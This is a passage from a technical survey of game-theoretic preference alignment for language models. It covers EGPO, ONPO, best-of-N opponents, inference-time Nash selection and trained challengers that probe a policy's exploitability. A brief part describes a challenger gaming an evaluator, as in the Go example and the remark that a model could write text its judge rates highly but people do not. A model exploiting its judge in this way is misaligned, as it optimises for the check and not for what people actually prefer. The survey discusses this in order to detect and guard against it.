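over pairs drawn uniformly from all n possible responses. Training to the minimum of this IPO-style loss would give the regularised best response to μ, but EGPO takes a single gradient step. In a softmax table, a step with learning rate ητn/4 moves every response's log-weight a fraction ητ of the way to its best-response value, and this is exactly a mirror-descent step. One gradient step with μ = πₜ therefore gives the prediction. The trainer then restores the old weights and takes one gradient step with μ = π̂ₜ. A single response sampled from μ, compared once with y and once with y′, can replace the exact win rates without biasing the gradient.

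The uniform sampling is essential to this result. If the pairs came from the current policy, each response's gradient would be proportional to its probability, and the updates to rare responses would be tiny. But uniform samples from the space of all texts are strings of random tokens, and Tiapkin and colleagues object that requiring them is impractical for language models. Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the current policy at temperature 2, choosing each token from the ten most probable. This temperature takes the square root of the token probabilities and renormalises them, which leaves the distribution over whole responses far from uniform. A response that was e⁴⁰ times as probable as another is still roughly e²⁰, or 500 million, times as probable.

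The equivalence also assumes a separate weight for each response. In a neural network, a gradient step for one pair changes the log-ratios of many other responses, so a single step no longer reproduces the half-step exactly. This representation error remains even though EGPO removes the inner loop.

### EGPO's convergence claims

For exact updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that each EGPO update multiplies the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium by at most 1 − ητ. The guarantee applies to the last policy, but it requires

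η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1).

With three responses and τ = 0.1, η can be at most 0.14, and at that value each update removes at least 1.4 per cent of the divergence. With 10^511 responses, the largest permitted step is too small to be useful.

This dependence on n looks avoidable. It comes from a step in the proof that bounds how much the expected preference can change when both players change their policies. Since every preference lies between 0 and 1, half the product of the distances the two policies move is a valid bound for any number of responses. With this bound, the same argument would allow exact updates with η up to 1/(τ + 1/2). At τ = 0.1, this limit is about 1.7, which would give a reduction of 17 per cent per update.

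If the estimated win rates have independent errors with variance parameter σ², the theorem adds 4σ² log(3n)/τ to the bound on the KL divergence. Keeping this term to 0.01 at τ = 0.1 takes about 2,200 yes/no comparisons per response in each half-step when n = 3, and about 1.2 million when n = 10^511. More updates do not reduce the term, so the analysis implicitly assumes growing batches, as Tiapkin and colleagues point out. Their own analysis makes a similar assumption explicitly.

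A second theorem covers the original, unregularised game. If the reference policy is uniform and τ is chosen to suit the target duality gap δ, the last policy reaches that gap after roughly 1/(ηδ) exact updates. Zhou and colleagues summarise this as order 1/δ, compared with 1/δ² for ordinary mirror descent. However, under their limit on η, the number of updates also grows in proportion to n.

### EGPO's experiments

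In simulations with ten responses and exact updates, the duality gap of the regularised game fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts. EGPO's lead over the other methods was largest at τ = 0.01. At larger values of τ, ordinary mirror descent did about as well as EGPO.

For the language-model test, Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma-2-2B as the preference model. They fine-tuned another on example answers and used it as both the starting policy and the reference policy. They ran every method for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, kept each method's two best checkpoints against the reference policy, and compared them in pairs. The ranges below cover these checkpoints.

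| Rival | EGPO's win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 76.9–77.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 73.6–74.2% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the current policy | 64.8–66.2% |
| Mirror descent with EGPO's loss and sampling | 56.4–57.9% |
| Nash-MD with EGPO's loss and sampling | 53.3–56.0% |
| MPO | 50.6–53.1% |

The mirror-descent row gives the best estimate of what the extra half-step contributes, because mirror descent is otherwise the same as EGPO. EGPO's larger lead over Online IPO reflects both the half-step and the flattened sampling. Mirror descent with flattened sampling beat Online IPO about 58 per cent of the time without the half-step, so the choice of training pairs accounts for roughly half of EGPO's advantage over Online IPO.

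The preference model that supplied the training labels also judged the final comparisons, so the results show only that EGPO did well at the game this model defines. Zhou and colleagues see evidence of non-transitive preferences, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the reference policy. The win rates don't fit a single scale neatly, but they contain no cycle, since the direct comparisons put all the policies in one consistent order, with EGPO first, MPO second and Nash-MD third.

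### Optimistic mirror descent for preferences

In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues add the optimistic prediction to INPO and drop the pull toward the reference policy. In each round of their method, Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), the predicted policy generates pairs of responses and a judge labels them. The model then trains twice on the same pairs with an INPO-style loss, once for the real step and once for the next prediction. This takes more training time but no extra responses or judgements.

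The theory bounds the duality gap of the average policy by 4√D/T after T rounds, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from any policy to the starting one. The bound for ordinary mirror descent is 4√D/√T. Ignoring the factor 4√D, guaranteeing a duality gap of 0.05 takes 20 rounds instead of 400. But the experiments run only a few rounds, as is usual in practice. In the three-response game, D is 1.61 and the ONPO bound after three rounds is 1.7, which is uninformative because no duality gap can exceed 1.

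ONPO's last policy is also guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium exponentially fast, provided that η is at most 1/8 and the equilibrium is unique. Uniqueness is unlikely for text, because if the judge treats two paraphrases identically, an equilibrium policy can divide their combined probability between them in any proportion.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 42.8 per cent with Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 35.3 for INPO, and 48.6 per cent with Llama-3-8B, compared with 44.2 for INPO. On Arena-Hard, ONPO scored 4.4 points higher than INPO with Mistral but 0.6 points lower with Llama. Mistral's average accuracy on six academic benchmarks barely changed, from 54.6 per cent before training to 55.4 after.

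We can't attribute these gains to faster convergence. The final ONPO model is a prediction, so it has trained on the last round's pairs one more time than an INPO model would. Giving INPO the same extra training would show how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues also selected the best and worst of eight responses and used step sizes between 67 and 200, while the theorem for the average policy allows at most 1/2. ONPO beat the other methods throughout that range. It could be robust to step size, or early stopping could have determined the effective step size, as it appears to have done for SPPO and INPO.

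### Optimistic multiplicative weights

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the EGPO paper, analysed the same pair of optimistic half-steps under an older name, optimistic multiplicative weights. They assume that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, rather than that the equilibrium is unique. This assumption allows for interchangeable paraphrases, though it is implausible for text.

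Earlier bounds on the length of the initial phase and on the exponential rate of convergence after it depended exponentially on 1/p, where p is the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. The new bounds depend on powers of p, allowing the initial phase to grow as 1/p⁶ and the rate to shrink as p³. Chen and colleagues believe that neither bound is tight. They also cite a proof that, for a broad class of methods including this one, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two choices.

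They list three requirements for a method to be usable with language models. The guarantee must cover the last policy, not just the average. The update must work with a network's parameters, which rules out methods that adjust the probabilities directly and then project them back so that they sum to one. And the method must not require solving an inner optimisation problem at every update. Optimistic multiplicative weights meets the last requirement by using EGPO's one-step loss, so it also requires uniform samples.

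The experiments used matrix games, with ten responses when the policy was a softmax table and 100 when it was a small network. The optimistic method converged exponentially with the tables and did better than the other methods with the networks. SPPO, MPO and ONPO, each limited to ten inner gradient steps, failed to converge despite an extensive search over settings, and took three to ten times as long to run. However, Chen and colleagues constructed most of the games to have an equilibrium that uses every response, so the tests mostly satisfied the theorem's main condition. They also lacked the resources for a language-model experiment.

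### Why the evidence on EGPO conflicts

Tiapkin and colleagues tested EGPO on their artificial preference games and concluded that two steps were not enough to stabilise a neural policy. The games measured something different from the language model experiment in which EGPO did well, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Tiapkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
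| Policy | Gemma-2-2B | Three-layer network, 128 hidden units |
| Task | Written answers to safety prompts | One of 100 actions, with a new random game for each prompt |
| Measure | Win rate against other trained policies | Exploitability in the regularised game |
| Policies reported | Two best checkpoints of ten | The whole training run |

A policy can beat its rivals while remaining easy to exploit, so both findings may be correct. Choosing the best checkpoints also hides any instability later in training. Tiapkin and colleagues found a related pattern in rock-paper-scissors at τ = 0.01, with one weight per response. EGPO's prediction step worked well, especially early in the run, but Nash Prox's slowly moving anchor worked better later. A short fine-tuning run may end while the prediction step is still helping.

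In EGPO's own simulations with 100 responses, a small network learned a single fixed game, but the network in Tiapkin and colleagues' artificial games had to play a different game for every prompt with the same weights, so an update for one game could disturb its policy in others. Tiapkin and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser, whereas the proof that one gradient step equals a half-step assumes plain gradient descent at a particular learning rate.

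Small learning rates could weaken EGPO further. Its stabilising effect is proportional to η², so it almost disappears when the network can be trained only with short steps, whereas an anchor's pull does not fade like this. Sampling noise can also hide the effect. In the three-response game with η = 1, the prediction changes b's win rate by 0.026, and detecting a change of that size at two standard errors takes about 2,900 yes/no comparisons against each opponent. Neither group tested these explanations separately.

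No direct comparison on a language model exists, because Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of theirs. They estimated that it would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, the same as Nash-MD, but for EGPO they blamed the reference implementation, which repeatedly moves the optimiser's state out of GPU memory and back. That time seems to come more from the software than from the method. Two gradient steps should take about twice as long as one, and saving and restoring the old weights should add little because they were training only small adapters.

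## Searching for a best response to test a trained policy

Tiapkin and colleagues define a policy's regularised exploitability as the difference between its value against itself and the value of a best response to it. The first value is easy to estimate because a policy always ties with itself, but the second can't be computed without the best response. They could measure exploitability in their artificial games because each prompt had a short list of possible actions, and a computer could try them all. With a language model, nobody can try every text that a rival might write.

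### What one opponent can prove

Testing a finished policy is still easier than training one, because the policy no longer changes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that fixing one player's policy turns a game into a single-agent problem whose optimal solution is the best response, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for it. Whatever opponent μ the search finds,

exploitability(π) ≥ P(μ ≻ π) − 1/2.

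An opponent's win rate against the trained policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. Winning 60 per cent of the time means that exploitability is at least 0.10, while winning half the time gives only the uninformative bound of zero.

The bound must also come from comparisons that were not used to choose the response. Suppose the policy is already at equilibrium, so no response beats it more than half the time, and each of 64 candidates beats it exactly half the time. A tester who estimates each candidate's win rate from 100 yes/no comparisons and keeps the highest will get an estimate of about 62 per cent on average, purely by chance. Re-estimating the chosen response's win rate from new comparisons removes this bias.

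In the regularised game, the value of the best response has a formula:

τ log(average of exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)), over y drawn from π_ref.

A tester can estimate this average from samples without training anything. For the starting policy of the three-response game at τ = 0.1, the average gives the exploitability of 0.048 mentioned earlier, and an estimate from ten samples with exact win rates is about 0.005 too low on average. But a small τ makes the average depend on rare responses. If a response wins 30 percentage points more often than the others, it counts about 20 times as much at τ = 0.1 and 10^13 times as much at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.01, such a response could dominate the average even if the reference policy writes it only once in a million samples, and a tester would probably never see it.

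### Best-of-N as an opponent

The cheapest opponent draws N responses from the frozen policy and submits the best one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive its exact distribution for a judge that ranks all responses strictly. The opponent submits y when none of the N samples ranks above y and at least one of them is y. If F(y) is the probability that one sample ranks no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it ranks lower, then

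π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

When the policy rarely produces the same response twice, the rank u of a single sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of N samples has density N u^(N−1). The mean of this density is the win rate, N/(N + 1), and the average of log(N u^(N−1)) under it is the KL divergence, which gives the two formulas stated earlier for best-of-n sampling. For N = 16, the win rate is 94.1 per cent and the divergence is 1.84.

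Repeated responses lower both figures, so *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives upper bounds on them. If a judge always ranked c above b and b above a, best-of-16 would beat the starting policy of the three-response game 84.9 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 1.18. Ties limit the win rate, because the starting policy already writes c in 30 per cent of its responses and best-of-16 can only tie with those.

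Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N solves an ordinary RLHF problem. Apart from a small correction for repeated responses, the reward is log F(y) and the penalty weight is 1/(N − 1). Best-of-N is therefore close to a regularised best response that uses the logarithm of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. The logarithm mainly penalises bad responses. Raising a win rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

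A win rate of 94.1 per cent gives no information about the quality of the tested policy, because under a strict ranking best-of-16 does equally well against any policy that rarely repeats itself. Real judges are less decisive than a strict ranking. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the scores of the policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed, best-of-16 wins about 81 per cent of the time when the standard deviation of the scores is 1, and about 59 per cent when it is 0.2. Its win rate therefore measures how much the policy's own responses vary in quality.

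When preferences cycle, the tester has to define "best", and the natural definition is the highest win rate against the frozen policy. With exact win rates in the three-response game, best-of-5 beats the starting policy 61.0 per cent of the time and best-of-16 beats it 63.9 per cent, close to the maximum of 64. The search succeeds because the policy often writes c, which is the best response to it. If the policy always wrote c, all 16 samples would be c and the result would be a tie, although a usually beats c. Drawing candidates from an earlier policy can help, since 16 samples from the starting policy include a at least once in 97 per cent of draws.

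Best-of-two has a simple form for any preferences. If the judge compares two samples once and keeps the winner, the resulting policy is

π₂(y) = 2π(y)P(y ≻ π),

which needs no partition function, because the average win rate of a policy's own responses is one half. This opponent wins 1/2 + 2v of its comparisons with π, where v is the variance of those responses' win rates. For the starting policy that is 51.8 per cent, compared with two-thirds under a strict ranking.

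The same variance gives a test for equilibrium in the unregularised game that takes little compute. Every response an equilibrium policy writes must tie against that policy, so its variance is zero. If three responses are drawn from a policy, the first beats both of the others with probability 1/4 + v, so a frequency clearly above 25 per cent rules out equilibrium. For the starting policy the frequency is 25.9 per cent, and detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 9,000 triples. Passing the test does not prove equilibrium, because "always c" also has a variance of zero and is not an equilibrium.

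### Distilling best-of-N into a network

Best-of-N takes N times as much compute to sample as the original policy. BOND trains a network to produce similar responses with a single sample. Its loss combines supervised training on best-of-N samples with a policy gradient whose reward is based on each response's estimated rank among samples from the old policy. In a summarisation experiment with N = 8, giving the two parts equal weight brought the network close to the best-of-N policy, as measured by KL divergence in both directions.

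Sessa and colleagues avoid a large N by repeating distillation with a small N. Under a strict ranking, taking the best of N samples from a best-of-N policy is the same as taking the best of N² samples from the original policy, so ten rounds of best-of-two equal best-of-1,024. Distillation can therefore build a strong opponent with little compute, as well as improve a policy.

With cyclic preferences, repeated rounds are no longer equivalent to a single round with a larger N. One round of best-of-two changes the starting policy to (0.156, 0.460, 0.384). Exploitability falls from 0.140 to 0.137, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium rises from 0.122 to 0.145. As with mirror descent, Jensen's inequality implies that no round can bring the policy closer to the equilibrium of this game.

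Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that repeated best-of-N converges to the equilibrium of a game whose payoff is the logarithm of the win rate. Without a KL penalty, that equilibrium also solves the ordinary preference game. Their proof assumes that preferences come from a reward and that the response with the higher reward always wins. These assumptions rule out cyclic preferences and mean that an equilibrium policy writes the top-scoring responses.

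With a penalty, they bound the distance between the solutions of the two games by 4n exp(−q/(4τ)), where n is the number of responses below the top score and q is the reference policy's probability of writing a top-scoring one. If q is 0.01 and there are 10^511 responses, the bound falls below 2, the largest possible distance, only when τ is smaller than about 0.000002.

Yang and colleagues' practical method, WIND, replaces best-of-N with a regularised mirror-descent step fitted by regression. It compares each training response with only one opponent, because least squares averages the labels across examples. It therefore needs two samples per prompt, whereas SPPO used five. After three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WIND scored 8.20 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.91 for SPPO and 7.78 for a variant of BOND. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, SPPO scored 80.9 per cent and WIND 79.3.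 They report one training run per method, so these small differences may not be reliable, and the benchmarks do not test how well a policy performs against a best response.

### A finite game among sampled responses

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, search for an equilibrium without training the model. For each prompt, they draw N responses from a base policy and use a preference model to compare every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 queries, or 2,016 for N = 64. These comparisons define a small game that a computer can solve exactly. The solution is a mixture of the N responses that, according to the preference model, none of them beats more than half the time.

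Their first method, Best-of-Nash, finds the mixture by linear programming. The second, Nash Mirror Descent, uses optimistic mirror descent and returns the average of its policies. Averaging, which is impractical for neural networks, works here because each policy is a list of N probabilities. For N = 64, their bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01 within the sampled game after 882 updates. Each update takes only a small matrix calculation.

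Responses outside the sample can still beat the mixture. In the three-response game, if no draw from the starting policy is c, the method outputs b (except in the rare case that every draw is a), and b usually loses to c. Averaged over all possible draws, the method's output has an exploitability of 0.058 for N = 5 and 0.007 for N = 16, compared with 0.14 for the starting policy. Sampling works very well here because there are only three responses to find.

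The general guarantee reflects this limitation. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base policy, and let C be the coverage coefficient, which equals one divided by the base policy's smallest probability for any response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC, provided that

N ≥ 4C log(2/ε).

In the three-response game, C is 5, so an error of 0.01 requires 106 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.15. C is at least the number of possible responses, so the condition cannot hold at N = 64 if there are more than 23. The guarantee therefore does not apply to open-ended text.

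Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this dependence by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Good average accuracy on ordinary samples does not protect against an opponent that concentrates on the preference model's mistakes. For example, if there are 100 equally likely responses and the preference model is wrong by 20 percentage points about one pair and right about the other 4,949, its root-mean-square error is below 0.003. Yet in their construction, every algorithm has a duality gap of at least 0.1 in one of two situations it cannot tell apart.

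In the experiments, an eight-billion-parameter preference model compared 64 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model of the same size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no part in the selection, then judged the selected response against a reference answer from the dataset. It judged each pair in both orders, and draws counted as half a win. The last column shows results for a simpler rule, which picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other candidates (its Borda score).

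| Dataset | Base policy | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Highest Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

All three selection rules clearly improve on the base policy, but with 100 prompts per dataset, the differences between the rules could easily be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues found that in 73.8 per cent of the sampled games, the response with the highest Borda score also beat every other candidate directly. In those games, the equilibrium consists of that response alone, and all three rules choose it. At most about a quarter of the games had a cycle among their strongest responses, so computing an equilibrium could not help much.

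In a small comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, one epoch of fine-tuning with Nash-MD-PG raised the score on HelpSteer2 from 34.2 to 41.5 per cent, whereas Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 per cent without training. But Best-of-Nash needs 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons for each prompt, while the fine-tuned model needs only one response. These experiments measure success against one reference answer per prompt and do not measure the duality gap that the theorem bounds.

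### Training a challenger

A trained challenger can learn to write responses that the tested policy almost never produces. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed this kind of test for board and card games in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). They freeze the tested policy and train a challenger network to beat it, using self-play-style reinforcement learning combined with a search over possible moves. The challenger's winnings give a lower bound on the policy's exploitability.

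In small games, this bound could be compared with the exact value. The table gives the total an opponent can gain by exploiting the policy from both seats. A2C is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The hold'em game limits bet sizes.

| Game | Frozen policy | Exact value | Found by the challenger | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Trained by A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
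| Leduc poker | Random moves | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| No-limit hold'em | Random moves | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| No-limit hold'em | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the challenger missed nearly a third of what it could have won even against a very simple policy that always calls.

In chess, the challenger learned to beat an AlphaZero-style agent trained on 50,000 batches, but not agents trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the challenger never won any early games against the stronger agents and so had nothing to learn from. A failed challenger may therefore reflect a weak search instead of a strong policy. Timbers and colleagues suggest using the amount of training a challenger needs as a further measure of the policy's strength, since a good chess player with one rare weakness can have the same exploitability as a player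 who always resigns.

In Go, the challenger beat a strong agent by exploiting the scoring rules. It played on until the board was almost full, and the agent then passed in a position that it wrongly evaluated as won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to the agent, but the computer's rules left those stones on the board. A challenger to a language model could similarly exploit the model's judge by writing text that the judge rates highly but people do not.

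The method transfers to language models with little change. The tester can generate the frozen policy's responses once and reuse them while training a challenger with the judge's preference as the reward. A challenger that starts as a copy of the policy initially wins half its comparisons, so it avoids the lack of early wins that Timbers and colleagues suspected in chess. It can still fail to learn if the policy, like "always c", no longer produces the responses that would beat it. An earlier checkpoint is then a better starting point. A KL penalty keeps the challenger near ordinary text, and its win rate, adjusted for both players' penalties, then bounds the regularised exploitability.

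Munos and colleagues effectively tested their starting model this way when they trained against the fixed reference policy, and the 94.3 per cent win rate means that model's exploitability is at least 0.44. Testing a final policy the same way would take another training run for each checkpoint. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day in their large games. In Leduc poker, their method took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation did in 30 microseconds.

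The Follower in Stackelberg training reads each response before replying. A perfect Follower would do at least as well as any opponent that writes without seeing the response, so its win rate would give an upper bound on exploitability. Against the starting policy of the three-response game, a perfect Follower wins 87 per cent of the time, which gives an upper bound of 0.37, while the true exploitability is 0.14. A trained Follower is imperfect, so its win rate gives neither an upper nor a lower bound.

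### The limits of win-rate tables

Most language-model studies instead compare a few checkpoints. Each win rate above 50 per cent in such a table gives a lower bound on the losing policy's exploitability. In Liu and colleagues' Llama experiment, COMAL's win rates under the training oracle imply an exploitability of at least 0.10 for iterated IPO and at least 0.14 for INPO. COMAL's strongest listed rival won only 39.8 per cent of comparisons against it, so the table gives no bound above zero for COMAL.

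A policy that beats every listed rival may still lose to one that is not listed. In the opening section's table of updates, the policy "always c" beats all four others: the starting policy (64.0 per cent of the time), the regularised best response (57.1), the mirror-descent policy (63.8) and the proximal-point policy (63.3). Ranking the policies by these win rates would put "always c" first, although it has the highest exploitability of the five.

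Adding stronger rivals doesn't necessarily help. The equilibrium policy of the three-response game ties with every opponent, so adding it would expose none of their weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues similarly found that in Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable policy won only about 30 per cent of what a best response could have won against the A2C agent, because equilibrium play avoids losses but doesn't target an opponent's mistakes. The most informative rival is one trained to beat the policy under test.

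### Which judge to use

Exploitability depends on the judge as well as the policy. The training oracle is the right judge for testing whether an algorithm solved the game it trained on, and disagreement from another model is not evidence that the algorithm failed. Testing whether the policy would remain hard to exploit under other preferences should involve a judge that had no part in training.

The choice of judge can change the ranking of methods. Under the training oracle in Liu and colleagues' Llama experiment, iterated IPO beat INPO 53.8 per cent of the time, and DPO beat single-pass IPO 52.8 per cent of the time. With GPT-4 as judge, INPO scored slightly higher than iterated IPO on AlpacaEval, and single-pass IPO scored higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, 38.9 to 33.0. The GPT-4 comparisons also used different opponents, and Arena-Hard used different prompts, so the change of judge may not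 explain the whole reversal.

The choice of judge matters more when the challenger is trained, because training pushes the challenger toward whatever the judge rewards. The tester can train the challenger with one judge, then evaluate it with that judge and a second one. If the challenger wins 80 per cent of comparisons under the first judge but only half under the second, its advantage probably comes from an error in the first judge. If it wins clearly under both, the policy is more likely to have a real weakness, although judges trained on similar data may share mistakes.
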